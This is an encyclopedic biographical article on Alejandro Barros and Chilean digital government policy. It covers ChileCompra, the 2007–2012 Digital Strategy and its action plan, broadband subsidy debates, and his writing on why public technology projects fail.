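# Alejandro Barros: career and work in Chilean digital government

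## Education, student politics and the start of ChileCompra

Alejandro Barros is a Chilean computer scientist who works on digital government, the use of information technology to run the state and deliver its services. In 2007 and 2008 he ran the executive secretariat of Chile's Digital Strategy, the national plan for digital development. He has worked as a consultant to governments and development banks, returned to the Universidad de Chile as an associate in 2010, and kept a blog on technology in the public sector.

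Much of the biographical detail about Barros comes from author notes that he probably supplied himself. His note on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog lists a master's degree in science, with a specialisation in computing, from the Universidad de Chile, but gives no year. There is firmer support for his link with the university, because its 2023 staff directory places him in the public management and policy group of the Industrial Engineering Department. Two other people named Barros work in neighbouring fields. The same directory lists Óscar Barros under information technology, and Tomás Barros wrote for a 2010 issue of Bits de Ciencia, the computer science department's magazine, that also carried an article by Alejandro Barros.

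### Student politics and a vote count

The 2010 article *Política pública en TI* is the main source for Barros's student years. In it, he recalls being one of the students "metidos en política" (mixed up in politics) at the university's engineering school, when many of them hoped to bring down the military dictatorship that had ruled Chile since 1973. He also recalls how a group of idealistic young people won the student federation (FECH) elections. They counted the votes on an Osborne, an early personal computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. The program they used was written in dBase, a database language, and Barros does not claim to have written it.

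He gives no year for the election either, but the history of the federation narrows it down. The regime suppressed the FECH after the coup, and a replacement, the FECECH, appeared in 1978. Brodsky, a former officer of the federation, writes in his 1987 book *Conversaciones con la FECH* that the university's military-appointed authorities created and protected this body, and that the *gremialistas*, a right-wing student movement, supported it politically. Its rules let students elect only two delegates per class. Those delegates then chose a new board together with the outgoing board, which the authorities had appointed, so even a large opposition majority could fail to change the leadership. On the teacher-training campus, opposition students in each class worked out how every member should vote so that both opposition candidates would get in, and they won about 90% of the delegates. The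 boards they won then called open elections. Students in other faculties did much the same over the following two or three years.

The official federation, the FECECH, dissolved itself in June 1984. According to Brodsky, the newly rebuilt FECH was already running its first volunteer work camps by January 1985. Its first election therefore fell in the second half of 1984, and the Osborne count almost certainly dates from then. Barros probably remembers the victory correctly but overstates how long the *gremialistas* had held the federation. He writes that it was more than fifteen years, but the FECECH was six years old when it dissolved, and before the coup the university reform movement had controlled the FECH.

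The opposition also used a computer to run its own count of the plebiscite of 5 October 1988, in which Chileans voted to end Augusto Pinochet's rule. It wanted to prevent the government from distorting the result. Álvarez Rubio's *La hazaña del recuento paralelo del plebiscito de 1988* describes about 1,100 collection centres covering more than 22,000 polling tables, with results faxed to a minicomputer in Santiago. The minicomputer had 8 megabytes of memory, 128 times as much as the Osborne. Most of the students who installed the equipment came from the same engineering school as Barros, but Álvarez Rubio does not mention him, and no evidence links him to the 1988 count.

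Barros says those years convinced him that public policy matters and that information technology has a part to play in a country's development. He adds that the economists and political scientists who designed most Chilean policy did not fully share this conviction, and as late as 2010 he complained that a few hard heads remained in think tanks and the Ministry of Finance.

### Digital government in Chile before 2007

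The terms used in digital government were not yet settled when Chile took it up. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2006), the ministry that coordinated state reform, defined electronic government as the use of information and communication technologies to carry out the business of the state. It distinguished the state's internal processes (e-administration), services to the public (e-services) and citizens' part in decisions (e-democracy). President Ricardo Lagos had also set out four stages in a presidential instruction of 11 May 2001. A public body first puts information online, then answers simple queries, then lets people complete a transaction electronically instead of visiting an office, and finally changes the service itself. Each agency was to manage its own technology, but the instruction required public bodies' systems to be able to exchange data (interoperability).

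Cortés-Morales, in *Resultados del gobierno digital*, traces the reform effort to the return of democracy in 1990, when the tax service, the civil registry, and the pension and health services began to reorganise their work around computers. These early cases persuaded senior politicians that technology could help modernise the state, and in December 1994 the government of Eduardo Frei Ruiz-Tagle set up an interministerial committee for that purpose. An information technology plan for 1998–2000 followed. Orrego, Osorio and Mardones (2012), in *Technological Innovation in Public Sector Reform*, describe it as an attempt to meet citizens' needs simply and quickly. In 1999 Chile also adopted its first national digital strategy, whose eleven priority actions included electronic public purchasing.

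Its successor was the Grupo de Acción Digital's *Agenda Digital* (2004). The group brought together government, business associations and universities from April 2003, under the government's technology coordinator. It agreed on 34 initiatives for 2004–2006 in six areas: access, education and training, electronic government, companies, the technology industry, and the legal framework. It aimed to double the number of homes with internet access to 900,000, train at least a million people, and raise the number of government procedures online from 170 to 300. The last target was passed early, as the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia counted 350 in January 2006. The group also reported that the state had satisfactorily completed ten of the eleven actions of 1999, though this was a brief assessment by a body that the government chaired. It reported that half the homes in the richest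 tenth of the population had internet access in 2003, against 0.7% in the poorest tenth.

### How ChileCompra works

*A 10 años de la implementación de un Sistema de Compras* traces ChileCompra, the state's electronic procurement system, to the state modernisation project of the 1990s, which had concluded that the way the state bought goods and services needed deep change. The political push came later, with the 2002 crisis over MOP-Gate, a corruption case named after the Ministry of Public Works. A master's thesis, *Estudio del sistema de compras públicas en Chile (ChileCompra)* (2021), treats the system as one of the responses to that crisis. Congress passed the procurement law, Law 19.886, in 2003, and ChileCompra formally began operating on 29 August of that year.

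The law required the public bodies it covers to seek quotes, invite bids and award contracts only through the electronic system, as García Jiménez (2016) explains in *El sistema electrónico de contratación pública chileno*. Apart from a closed list of exceptions, an agency cannot award a contract to a supplier whose bid arrived by any other route. The law therefore skipped the stage, described in the 2001 instruction, at which the electronic channel is only an alternative to in-person service.

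An agency that needs to buy something first picks a procedure. It can invite bids from anyone (a public tender) or only from selected suppliers (a private tender), and in limited cases it can contract directly. It can also order under a framework agreement that ChileCompra has already tendered on behalf of many agencies. In a public tender, the agency posts the call and its conditions on the trading platform, now called Mercado Público, and suppliers submit their bids there. The agency must publish any clarifications or changes to the conditions, and afterwards the result, where anyone can read them for free. The Ministerio de Hacienda, the finance ministry, describes the last steps: the agency awards the purchase, the parties sign a contract, and the agency issues a purchase order that the supplier accepts. A bidder who thinks the agency acted illegally or arbitrarily can go to a specialised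 procurement court.

By October 2003, according to the Grupo de Acción Digital, 78% of the state's purchases went through ChileCompra, and 29,000 of the 48,000 companies registered as suppliers were making offers. Use was this high only weeks after the formal start, so many agencies and suppliers were probably already using the platform before the law took effect.

### Would small firms lose out?

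Barros names Conapyme, a confederation of small and medium-sized companies, and other trade associations as the system's main detractors. They argued that only large companies would sell to the state, because selling would now require a computer and an internet connection, which small companies did not have. One association leader nicknamed the system "Santiagovende" ("Santiago sells", where ChileCompra means "Chile buys"), on the view that it would favour big corporations in the capital.

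The premise was largely correct. According to the Grupo de Acción Digital's figures, nearly every large and medium-sized company was online in 2003, while 60% of small companies and 85% of microenterprises had no internet access. The inference that companies without access would be excluded was weaker. They could get a connection, particularly if the state was a customer worth having, and in the meantime their owners could use one of 1,300 public internet centres or a cybercafé. The Digital Agenda relied on companies making more effort to get online once dealing with the state electronically saved them time and money.

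The associations' argument also left out the benefits to small companies. An open platform makes tenders easier to find, so a workshop in the far south can read a call on the same day as a Santiago supplier, without knowing anybody in the ministry. García Jiménez links the platform's design to this purpose, since Chile's geography isolates some regions and a central marketplace could reach more suppliers. It is unclear whether the platform's defenders made this argument at the time. Barros, who counts himself among them, admits that they had only intuition to support their position and calls the opponents' logic impeccable.

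By 2010 Barros believed that ChileCompra had democratised public purchasing in economic terms. He wrote that small and medium-sized companies accounted for 37% of the amount traded in public procurement, more than double their share of the national economy. He gave no source for the 37%. The comparison implies that these companies made up less than 18.5% of the economy, but he did not say whether he measured their share by sales, output or something else. It is also unclear whether the figure includes microenterprises, which he mentioned when introducing the example but not when giving the number.

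Other figures make the claim plausible but don't confirm it. Around 2020, micro, small and medium-sized companies sold about US$6.4 billion of the US$11.5 billion that passed through the system in a year, or 55%. A rise from 37% to 55% over a decade is believable, but the two figures don't establish a trend because the later one includes microenterprises and the earlier one may not. García Jiménez reports a more familiar statistic, that micro and small companies made up 96% of more than 124,000 suppliers, but it is less useful here because it measures their share of companies, not of spending. Thousands of small suppliers could each win one minor order while a few corporations took most of the money. Whichever definition is used, small companies did sell to the state, and the 55% is good evidence against the associations' forecast that only large companies would.

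Barros gives little evidence that ChileCompra caused the result, because he offers no figure for the years before the system. The platform may have changed a great deal for small companies if they had a tenth of the state's business when tenders ran on paper, but it changed little if they already had a third. The national economy is a poor substitute for that baseline because the state buys a different mix of things. Mining companies and banks make up a large part of the economy, but a school that needs repairs or a clinic that needs catering does not buy from them. Small companies could therefore hold a larger share of public purchasing than of the economy under any method of tendering.

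The number of small companies with internet access had tripled between 1998 and 2003, according to the Grupo de Acción Digital, and the Digital Agenda set out to bring 60% of them online. Lack of access, the barrier that worried the associations, was therefore becoming less common for reasons partly separate from ChileCompra. Their forecast was wrong, but the mistake is more forgivable than Barros allows, and it is harder to tell how much credit ChileCompra deserves. A fair test would compare small companies' share of similar purchases before and after each agency joined the platform.

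Policies that directly favour small suppliers are a further complication for later years. One is Compra Ágil, a simplified method for small purchases. El Austral de Temuco's *Montos transados en ChileCompra en La Araucanía crecieron un 8%* (2021) reported that micro, small and medium-sized companies won 82% of the more than US$80 million traded this way between April and December 2020. That was well under 1% of a year's procurement, too little to explain the 55%. The procurement law reform that the Ministerio de Hacienda presented in 2023 went further, with a new chapter on the participation of smaller companies. La Tercera (2025) described a study that will measure the economic and social impact of procurement reforms, with reports due in 2026 and 2027. The study covers only the recent reforms, so it is unlikely to settle an argument about 2003.

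Barros's role in the start of ChileCompra is unclear. In the 2010 article, he says that the effect of technology on small business touched him directly and that he belonged to the group that defended the system's installation. He could have done so as an employee of the procurement office, a consultant or an outside advocate. His author note at the Inter-American Development Bank lists public procurement among his specialities but no position in ChileCompra, and neither text gives dates for his involvement. The earliest government post mentioned in either text is one he took up in 2007.

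## Executive secretary of Chile's Digital Strategy, 2007–2008

As executive secretary, Barros ran a small office in the Ministry of Economy that worked for the Committee of Ministers for Digital Development, which oversaw the Digital Strategy.

### The committee and its secretariat

The committee was probably created in February 2007, although Barros attributes it to a presidential decree of 2006 in a footnote to his 2010 article. Ministerio de Economía's *Acuerdo Marco de Colaboración* (2007), an agreement with Microsoft from May of that year, cites a presidential instruction of 2 February 2007 as creating the committee, and the committee's own documents give the same month.

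The economy minister chaired the committee, whose other members were the ministers of finance, education, transport and telecommunications, and the Secretaría General de la Presidencia. President Michelle Bachelet instructed them to design and follow up a digital strategy, approve Chile's first technology policy, agree on a national plan of projects, and recruit a council of foreign advisers. Her instruction also reassigned digital government. According to the Subsecretaría de Hacienda's *Estudio de la Modernización del Estado en Chile desde el año 1990* (2024), it had until then belonged to a reform programme in the Secretaría General de la Presidencia, and part of that programme's team joined the new secretariat.

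The secretariat proposed initiatives, coordinated the agencies that would carry them out and monitored their progress. It met representatives of the five ministries every two weeks. The ministers met only four times in the committee's first fourteen months, although by April 2008 they were planning to meet monthly.

Barros held the post in 2007–2008, according to his author note, which doesn't give the months. He started no earlier than February 2007 and was in office by December, when the published strategy quoted him as executive secretary. He left in 2008, but it is unclear whether he was still in office when the secretariat finished its Action Plan in April.

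### From draft to published strategy

In September, the secretariat completed a discussion draft, Comité de Ministros para el Desarrollo Digital's *Estrategia de Desarrollo Digital 2007-2012* (2007). It concluded that the Chilean state had moved ahead of the rest of the country. In a World Economic Forum ranking of 122 countries, Chile came 31st overall, 11th for government use of information technology and 9th for online public services. It came only 49th for infrastructure, 46th for individual use and 102nd for the quality of public education. The Economist Intelligence Unit ranked Chile first in Latin America but gave it 4.6 out of 10 for connectivity, against 7.8 for Finland and 7.3 for New Zealand, the two countries the secretariat took as models. Most companies had an internet connection but made little use of it, and town halls and hospitals were well behind the tax service.

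The secretariat also thought earlier digital agendas had been too static, because each was a fixed set of projects with an end date. It proposed a plan in which initiatives could be added or dropped as technology, markets and government priorities changed. A working group of people from inside and outside government would first survey a problem, then rank possible initiatives by impact and urgency. The agency responsible would usually design and run those chosen.

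After a public consultation the committee issued the final text, Comité de Ministros para el Desarrollo Digital's *Estrategia Digital 2007-2012* (2007), with a foreword by the economy minister, Alejandro Ferreiro. It is dated December 2007, though the ministry later gave January 2008 as the month of publication. It had four lines of action:

- projects and programmes in education, electronic government, companies and connectivity
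- a technology policy covering the law, technical standards, free software and network security
- support for the technology industry
- the design of a lasting institution for digital policy

Ferreiro thanked those who took part in the consultation but did not say what they had changed. Between the two versions, the advisory council grew from 16 seats to 27, and the new members included the digital rights group Derechos Digitales and Conapyme, the small-business confederation that had opposed ChileCompra. The committee also added an evaluation stage to the working method. The second version promised to double investment in information technology, while the first had promised only to raise it "significantly".

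The passage on institutions became milder. In the September draft, the secretariat wrote that leadership of digital policy had passed between different parts of government, and that this had not necessarily been harmless. In the December version, the committee wrote instead that these leaders had helped to build a digital culture. The goal also changed from studying and implementing a robust institution to strengthening the development of one. The committee still described a lasting institution as a key task for the period, but left out the criticism that explained why one was needed.

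Only two of the eleven general goals for 2012 were numerical: doubling broadband connections and doubling the rate of investment in information technology. The committee gave no starting figure for investment, which makes that goal hard to check. The education targets were much more precise and included equipping 16,500 primary classrooms, connecting about 4,000 schools to a dedicated network, and cutting the number of pupils per computer from about 30 to 10.

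One short statement in the strategy appears under Barros's own name. He said that companies still used technology in very basic ways, that fewer than 3% used it in their production processes, and that more sophisticated use would require strong alliances between the state and business. The rest of the strategy is the collective work of the secretariat, the committee and their working groups.

### The 2008–2010 Action Plan

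The secretariat meant to finish the plan of projects by the end of 2007, but it appeared in April 2008 as the Ministerio de Economía's *Plan de Acción Digital 2008-2010* (2008), with 25 initiatives and 54 projects in six areas. Most of the initiatives had a target and a named agency, which made the plan far easier to check than the strategy.

| Area | Main target for 2010 | Position in the plan | Lead body for the target |
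|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 2.3 million homes with broadband | 1.1 million homes with internet | Undersecretariat of Telecommunications (Subtel) |
| Electronic government | Data exchange for 37 procedures | First phase, with five institutions | Ministry of Economy |
| Companies | 4,000 companies using technology in production | 2,000 companies | Corfo, the state development agency |
| Education | 10 pupils per computer | 29 pupils per computer | Enlaces, the school technology programme |
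| Technology services for foreign clients | Exports of US$1 billion | More than US$150 million | Council for Global Technology Services |
| Law and other conditions | A bill on computer crime; free software for all public bodies | Older laws in force | Ministry of Economy |

People applying for a pension or a housing benefit often had to collect certificates from one public office and hand them in at another. The secretariat planned to integrate these services through a shared platform, which would let the pensions institute and the housing ministry get the data directly from the tax service, the civil registry and the treasury. Other electronic government projects included a new guide to government procedures, a search engine for all state websites, information by text message and electronic medical leave certificates.

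The secretariat depended heavily on other agencies to carry out the plan. The Ministry of Economy had sole responsibility for only eight of the 25 initiatives. Enlaces had six, Subtel had three, and the rest belonged to bodies such as the health ministry and ChileCompra. The secretariat could monitor these agencies and help them when it had the resources, but it did not manage them. It now ranked initiatives by impact and feasibility instead of urgency, and its working method no longer included the evaluation stage added in December.

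The programme for strengthening the strategy spent its money slowly. The *Ley de Presupuestos Año 2008* (2008), published by Dipres, the government's budget office, allotted it 3,411 million pesos. About 77% of this was foreign borrowing, probably the Inter-American Development Bank loan that Ministerio de Economía mentions in its account of electronic government. The programme's budget later rose to 4,110 million pesos, but Dipres' *Informe de Ejecucion Trimestral Periodo 2008* (2008) shows that it had spent just 130 million by the end of June. By the end of September it had spent 424 million, or 10%, according to Dipres. It had received 1,224 million pesos by then, so a shortage of cash does not explain the delay. These figures exclude what agencies such as Enlaces spent from their own budgets, and they may cover months after Barros had left.

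The promise of free software was hard to reconcile with the Microsoft agreement that Ferreiro had signed in May 2007. Microsoft agreed to provide free email and messaging accounts for up to 15 million citizens, software for municipal websites, and training for teachers and unemployed young people. APC, an international network of organisations concerned with internet access and rights, objected that the government had signed without inviting bids and had let the company place its products in much of the digital plan. The agreement described the collaboration as voluntary, and Microsoft was to pay for much of it. These terms only partly answer the objection, because free accounts for most of the population could make it costly for the state to change supplier later. The agreement does not name Barros, and whether he had any part in it is unknown.

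### What the government carried out

Sebastián Piñera's government, which took office in March 2010, wrote in its action plan for 2010–2014 that the strategy had been carried out along its main lines and in accordance with its principles. Piñera had defeated the coalition that wrote the strategy, so his government had no partisan reason to praise it. But the judgement is a single sentence, with no figures, in a plan entrusted to the same secretariat.

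Ten institutions, twice as many as in the first phase, were using the data exchange platform for 35 procedures, close to the 2008 plan's target of 37. A later study by the Subsecretaría de Hacienda credited the Bachelet government with 37 procedures, 30 information services and five institutions. These figures match the 2008 plan exactly, so the study probably reports the targets as results. Barros contributed to the study as an expert, so it is also weak as independent evidence. It does record one failure, a system to bring together information on government support for businesses, which the government built and later discontinued.

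The target of 2.3 million connected homes was probably out of reach. Barros wrote in 2010 that close to two million homes were online, but a footnote to the same article gives 36% of homes in December 2009, or about 1.6 million by his own count of households. Either figure is a large increase from 1.1 million in late 2007, but far below the target with a year to go.

Exports of technology services did better, at almost US$1 billion according to Gobierno de Chile. The starting point is uncertain because the 2008 plan referred to quadrupling exports to reach that amount, which implies US$250 million, but elsewhere put current exports at just over US$150 million. Growth of that size in two years suggests that the later total covers a wider range of services. The number of government procedures online hardly changed, from 420 in the 2007 strategy to "more than 400" in 2010.

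Mercado, who directs a degree in information management at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado, is less generous. She calls the results of Chile's digital plans since 1999 "bastante modestos" (quite modest). She includes the 2007–2012 strategy but does not assess it separately. Her view is compatible with the Piñera government's, since a government can carry out most of its projects without changing much. The surviving figures fit that reading because they show a working data platform and many more homes online, but few signs that public services had become integrated across the state.

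### The case for a permanent institution

In the 2010 article, Barros wrote that Chile had tried three ways of running digital policy: a state modernisation committee, an undersecretary of economy who was also the government's chief information officer, and finally the committee of ministers he had served. He said each had successes and failures, but all were temporary because presidents had created them by decree or instruction. He wanted a permanent undersecretariat under the economy minister to take over the work of both the Digital Strategy and Subtel.

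Subtel both promoted telecommunications and regulated the companies that provided them. Barros called this arrangement schizophrenic and proposed moving regulation to a separate superintendency, like those for electricity, water and gas. He did not elaborate, but an agency that needs companies to build networks has a reason to go easy on them when they overcharge or provide poor service.

In August 2010, Piñera kept the committee and used another presidential instruction to enlarge it from five ministers to nine and give its secretariat a say in technology spending before it entered the budget. The committee thus survived a change of government and within months gained powers that a new law might have taken years to grant. But the next president could undo the change just as quickly, which partly supports Barros's complaint.

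The lead moved again. *Subtel finaliza trabajo de la Agenda Digital 2013-2020* (Gobierno de Chile, 2013) reports that Subtel, not the Ministry of Economy, delivered the next digital agenda to Piñera. In about six years, digital policy had passed from the presidency's ministry to the economy ministry and then to telecommunications. A permanent undersecretariat would probably have prevented some of these moves, but it would not necessarily have solved the problem of 2008, when the programme was slow to spend the money it had. Barros was still working on this institutional question in 2025, when he proposed a national agency in *Borrador Propuestas Transformación Digital del Estado de Chile 2026-2030*.

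### Two ways to subsidise broadband

Barros's other question in the 2010 article was how to connect the next million homes. He had worked on it during the presidential campaign that had just ended, as part of Océanos Azules, a citizens' organisation that prepared policy for former president Eduardo Frei. Frei lost to Piñera, so Barros was writing about the programme of the side he had just campaigned against.

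Barros counted more than 2.5 million families without a connection. A university study had found that about 800,000 households were not interested, and others lived where no company offered service, but he considered cost the main obstacle. By his account, Piñera's programme included US$300 million a year in demand subsidies, which help households pay for a connection. Barros preferred that the state help pay for new networks, as a partner or through grants, and keep demand subsidies to a minimum. He also favoured open access, under which competing providers sell their services over the same network, as in Australia.

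If his diagnosis is right and families stay offline because they cannot afford the monthly bill, the direct remedy is to help them pay it. US$300 million would give 2.5 million homes US$10 a month each for a year, which could matter a great deal to a poor family. But the state would have to pay it every year, and where there is only one provider, the company could raise its prices and keep part of the money. Building networks is slower, but it can lower prices for everyone if it brings in competitors. The argument for subsidising networks therefore depends on open access, because a subsidised network with a single seller might leave prices where they were.

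Barros's main evidence was that the most connected countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, were launching large programmes of public investment in networks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the programmes were new and cannot explain why those countries were already ahead. Chile also had experience with supply subsidies, through a fund that paid companies to extend their networks to unprofitable rural areas. The 2008 plan relied on this kind of subsidy to reach 90% of the rural population. It suits places with no service, but Chile's rural experience is weaker evidence for using it in city neighbourhoods that already have cable.

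Alfredo Barriga, who had coordinated the digital policy group for Piñera's campaign, held Barros's old post in 2010, though he may not have been his immediate successor. *Entrevista Alfredo Barriga*, published in the same university magazine, records his interview with Piquer. He named universal broadband and a computer for every child as the proposals he had defended most strongly. He said every candidate had come to accept universal broadband, so his dispute with Barros was about how to achieve it. He put more weight on use than on either kind of subsidy. Good online services already existed that even he, a specialist, had not heard of, and he thought that promoting them would create demand and make broadband more profitable to provide. That approach could reach the 800,000 uninterested households, which cheaper bills or new cables would do little to persuade.

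Once in office, Piñera's government did not adopt the US$300 million subsidy in its 2010–2014 plan. It chose to lower prices first, by admitting companies that build networks and rent them to other providers, auctioning mobile spectrum and buying international capacity jointly with neighbouring countries. It would study a graduated subsidy for the poorest households only after that.

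## University research and consulting for governments

After leaving the Digital Strategy, Barros combined consulting with work at the Centro de Sistemas Públicos (CSP), the public management centre of the Universidad de Chile's Industrial Engineering Department. His association with the centre probably began in 2010, when Mario Waissbluth became its academic director. The earliest firm evidence is in the May 2012 acknowledgements of *polisDigital* (Barros, Ruiz and colleagues, 2012), where Barros thanks Waissbluth and calls the centre the home of his academic affections. By 2016 his title was *académico asociado* (associate academic), and he was still using it in December 2020. This is a title of the centre, so it does not show that he held the university rank of associate professor.

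### Consulting work

In the same acknowledgements, Barros thanked his business partner, Roberto Riveros, and the staff of a firm called e.nable. The wording suggests that the two men ran the firm together, but Barros did not explain what it did or what position he held there.

A biographical note printed with Tesoro's interview *Participación y Colaboración en e-Gobierno* (2016), in the bulletin of a Latin American and Caribbean e-government network, has the fullest list of Barros's clients. According to the note, Barros had consulted for the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and worked on digital development policy in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Uruguay, Kenya and Togo, among others. In his note on the IDB's blog, Barros adds the United Nations and its development programme (UNDP).

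The list of countries is plausible but hard to check because it includes no projects or dates. Barros could have advised a ministry in a listed country for a year or run a two-day workshop there. The 2016 note is also the only evidence that he served as a *perito judicial*, an expert who advises Chilean courts on computing questions, and it names no court or case.

Two other texts give some support for his link with the IDB. In *Gobierno electrónico*, Barros (2011) recalled a recent meeting organised by the bank on single windows for foreign trade, which let companies file their import and export paperwork in one place. The slides for his *La digitalización de las pensiones* show that he also taught on the bank's Global Pensions Programme. Both texts show that he had professional contact with the bank, but neither proves that it hired him as a consultant.

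The best-documented assignment is a study for Chile's finance ministry, which Barros led from September to December 2015 after a public tender. In *Estudio para una Gobernanza Digital en Chile*, Barros, Campero and Cabello (2016) argued that the Chilean state had lost momentum. Chile had fallen from 22nd to 33rd in the United Nations ranking of digital government between 2003 and 2014. Uruguay and Spain had started lower and overtaken it, which the consultants attributed to the stronger institutions those countries had built. The inference is shaky, because other countries may have built strong institutions and gained little.

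They proposed a digital government agency under the Secretaría General de la Presidencia, with a council of ministers as its board. The agency would set standards in areas such as security and digital identity, and manage data centres, telecommunications and software licences that all public bodies could share.

The agency would need at least 60 professionals and 12,755 million pesos a year. The consultants estimated that the treasury would contribute 34,155 million pesos over three years, after which the agency would rely on its own income, mainly from service agreements with other public bodies. That income would have to rise from 5,000 million pesos in the third year to 20,000 million in the fourth. The agency could cover its costs with much less, but the treasury would recover its money by the eighth year only if income came within about 2% of the forecast. Other agencies would also pay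 for the services from their own budgets, so the state as a whole would save money only if the shared services cost less than the ones they replaced.

The finance ministry had commissioned a separate study of the same question from the OECD. According to the Subsecretaría de Hacienda's *Desarrollo Digital del Estado en Chile* (2024), the government implemented neither model.

### *polisDigital* and the generations of digital government

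*polisDigital* is a book of reflections on public policy for digital development. Most of its material came from Barros's own website, and friends had told him that he had already written enough for a book. The cover lists Claudio Ruiz, Alberto Cerda and Hugo Martínez alongside Barros, but the copyright page credits the other three as collaborators. Martínez wrote the chapter on technology in education. The CSP sponsored the book, and its open licence lets anyone copy, adapt or sell it if they credit the author and release any adaptations under the same licence.

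Former president Ricardo Lagos wrote the prologue. He argued that digital policy needed stronger institutions to survive changes of government, much as Barros had argued in 2010. Lagos also defended the results of his own Digital Agenda, so he was not a neutral source on Chile's progress.

Of the book's ideas, Barros has most often reused its division of digital government into generations. He described four generations to Tesoro in 2016, and the 2024 case study, which he helped prepare, includes a fifth.

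| Generation | Approximate dates | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1990–2000 | Buy equipment and automate existing work |
| Second | 2000–2005 | Redesign processes and use the web to deal with citizens |
| Third | 2006–2010 | Share infrastructure between agencies and offer portals for government procedures |
| Fourth | 2011–2016 | Let citizens contribute ideas through social networks and other web tools |
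| Fifth | From 2017 | Make digital services the default, with cloud computing, large-scale data analysis and, in future, automated decisions |

For example, in the first generation, a clerk types a pension application into a computer but follows the same steps as before. In the second, the pension office removes unnecessary steps and puts the form online. In the third, it gets the applicant's birth record directly from the civil registry. In the fourth, pensioners help decide how the service should work. In the fifth, a computer might approve a routine application without an official.

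The four stages in Lagos's 2001 instruction described the progress of an individual public body, while Barros's generations describe the whole state in a given period. This makes the generations easy to remember but hard to match with events. For example, the 2024 version places electronic purchasing in the third generation, which begins in 2006, but ChileCompra dates from 2003. Barros told Tesoro that the dates were only a guide.

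In 2015 Barros and his fellow consultants were still recommending that Chile create shared data centres and software licences, although the third generation was supposed to be the age of shared services. Barros told Tesoro that Latin America had only a few small, local examples of bringing citizens into policymaking, which was supposed to define the fourth generation, and that these examples depended more on individual leaders than on any policy. He also wondered how far users should initiate public policy.

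The generations therefore describe reformers' aims better than what most agencies had done. This is also true of the fifth generation. In 2019, Chile passed its Digital Transformation Law, which requires public bodies to conduct their procedures electronically. The pandemic then forced agencies to move services online in a hurry, and Subsecretaría de Hacienda acknowledges that they often did not rethink those services. The case study also applies the five generations to every country in the region, but it cites only Barros for this.

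### Why public technology projects fail

In *Proyectos Tecnológicos en el Sector Público*, Barros (2020) gave an account of why government technology projects go wrong. He drew mainly on ten years of consulting work designing and evaluating projects in Latin America, supplemented by published surveys. He did not select a sample of projects or compare failed projects with successful ones.

He gives four examples of failure, following a study by the consultancy PwC:

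- HealthCare.gov, the website for Barack Obama's health reform, in 2013
- a German system for charging lorries tolls, which cost the state more than €1.6 billion in losses
- smart electricity meters in the Australian state of Victoria, whose costs tripled
- the National Programme for IT in England's health service, which began in 2002 and ended in 2012

Barros puts the cost of the English programme at about £6 billion, but the newspaper article he cites has £10 billion in its headline, and he does not explain the difference. All four cases come from rich countries, and he names no project in Latin America, where he gained his experience. A consultant may have good reasons not to name clients, but readers can't check his main evidence.

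He identifies six common errors. Agencies demand very advanced technology without checking whether local companies have people who can work with it. They design projects that are too large to manage. They leave decisions to the computing department, with little support from senior managers or the departments that will use the system. Halfway through a project, they change what they outsource without reorganising their own teams. Project leaders leave, and their successors want to redefine everything. Politicians announce deadlines that the technical work cannot meet.

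His main remedy is to divide huge projects ("whales") into smaller ones ("dolphins"), each with its own deadline, budget and results. For example, if a health ministry plans a four-year patient records system and nothing works until the end, a new minister in the third year can cancel it and leave hospitals with nothing. If the ministry first delivers appointment booking and then prescriptions, hospitals keep whatever is already running. Smaller projects also limit the damage from technical mistakes.

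This is good advice, but the pieces must eventually work together. That requires agreeing on common data and standards before building the first one, a difficulty Barros does not discuss. Chile's data exchange platform, which added institutions in phases, suggests that this is possible.

The other remedies concern how governments buy and manage technology. Barros objects to tenders that ask companies for a fixed price before the agency understands its own problem. He wants agencies to seek the best value over a system's life, including annual running costs, instead of the lowest bid. He also complains that agencies rarely share lessons, so the state pays several times for similar finance and personnel systems. Barros thinks a public manager should tell a minister who demands a system in two months that things take as long as they take.

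Barros believes that these projects have also become harder. Early systems replaced paper, but many new ones must replace software that thousands of people already use, without interrupting the service. Officials have become more afraid of risk as public trust has fallen, and some adopt unfamiliar methods because they are fashionable. He is particularly wary when an agency adopts agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles, but still manages the project in the traditional way.

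The surveys Barros cites only partly support his pessimism. The Standish Group, a consultancy, found in 2015 that 21% of government technology projects succeeded and 24% failed or were abandoned. Barros says it counts a project as successful if it met its original cost and time estimates and expectations about its results. If politicians set impossible deadlines, as he says they do, many projects cannot meet this definition, even if their systems turn out to be useful. To show that agile methods do not guarantee success, he cites a British finding that 12% of agile projects failed completely. That is half the failure rate for government projects in the 2015 survey, although the two surveys may not define failure in the same way.

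Without a comparison group, it is also unclear which of the six errors matter most. Nearly every long public project changes leaders, including some that succeed. Barros's list is most useful as a set of warnings from an experienced practitioner, and an agency could check a new project against it in an afternoon.

### The study of state reform, 1990–2023

In 2024, Barros was one of the specialists on a CSP study of how the Chilean state had changed since the return of democracy. The finance ministry commissioned it through a public tender, and the team worked from April to July. Waissbluth led the study, with Pablo González as academic director. The full report for Subsecretaría de Hacienda lists Barros as a specialist in public management, and a later presentation adds information technology. His clearest contribution was to the case study on digital government, which credits his expert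 help.

The researchers compared the promises in each government's programme with the reforms it carried out, over eight presidential terms. They prepared twelve case studies, on subjects from ChileCompra to pensions, with the help of outside specialists. They also surveyed people who knew the state well, including former ministers, members of parliament, heads of agencies and academics.

The team counted 254 "substantive" reforms, meaning changes to the aims and content of public policy. The total excludes many changes to how institutions were organised. Waissbluth's presentation of the study for Subsecretaría de Hacienda assigns 77 to 1990–2005, 103 to 2006–2017 and 74 to 2018–2023, or about five, nine and twelve a year respectively. The team nevertheless concluded that Chile's progress had slowed in recent years. The rising rate is compatible with that conclusion because the count gives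 a minor programme the same weight as a new system of criminal justice. The total is good evidence that governments kept reforming through repeated crises, but it does not show that later governments achieved more.

On average, governments fulfilled 39% of the reform measures in their programmes. Many other reforms were responses to corruption scandals and other crises. The team found little long-term planning before 2018, when Sebastián Piñera's second government created a permanent advisory council and a modernisation secretariat. Nadia Cabello (2025), in the El Mercurio newspaper article *Proyecto de Constitución de 2023 incluía crear un Consejo de evaluación*, described the study as one of the few attempts, perhaps the only one, to review all these changes.

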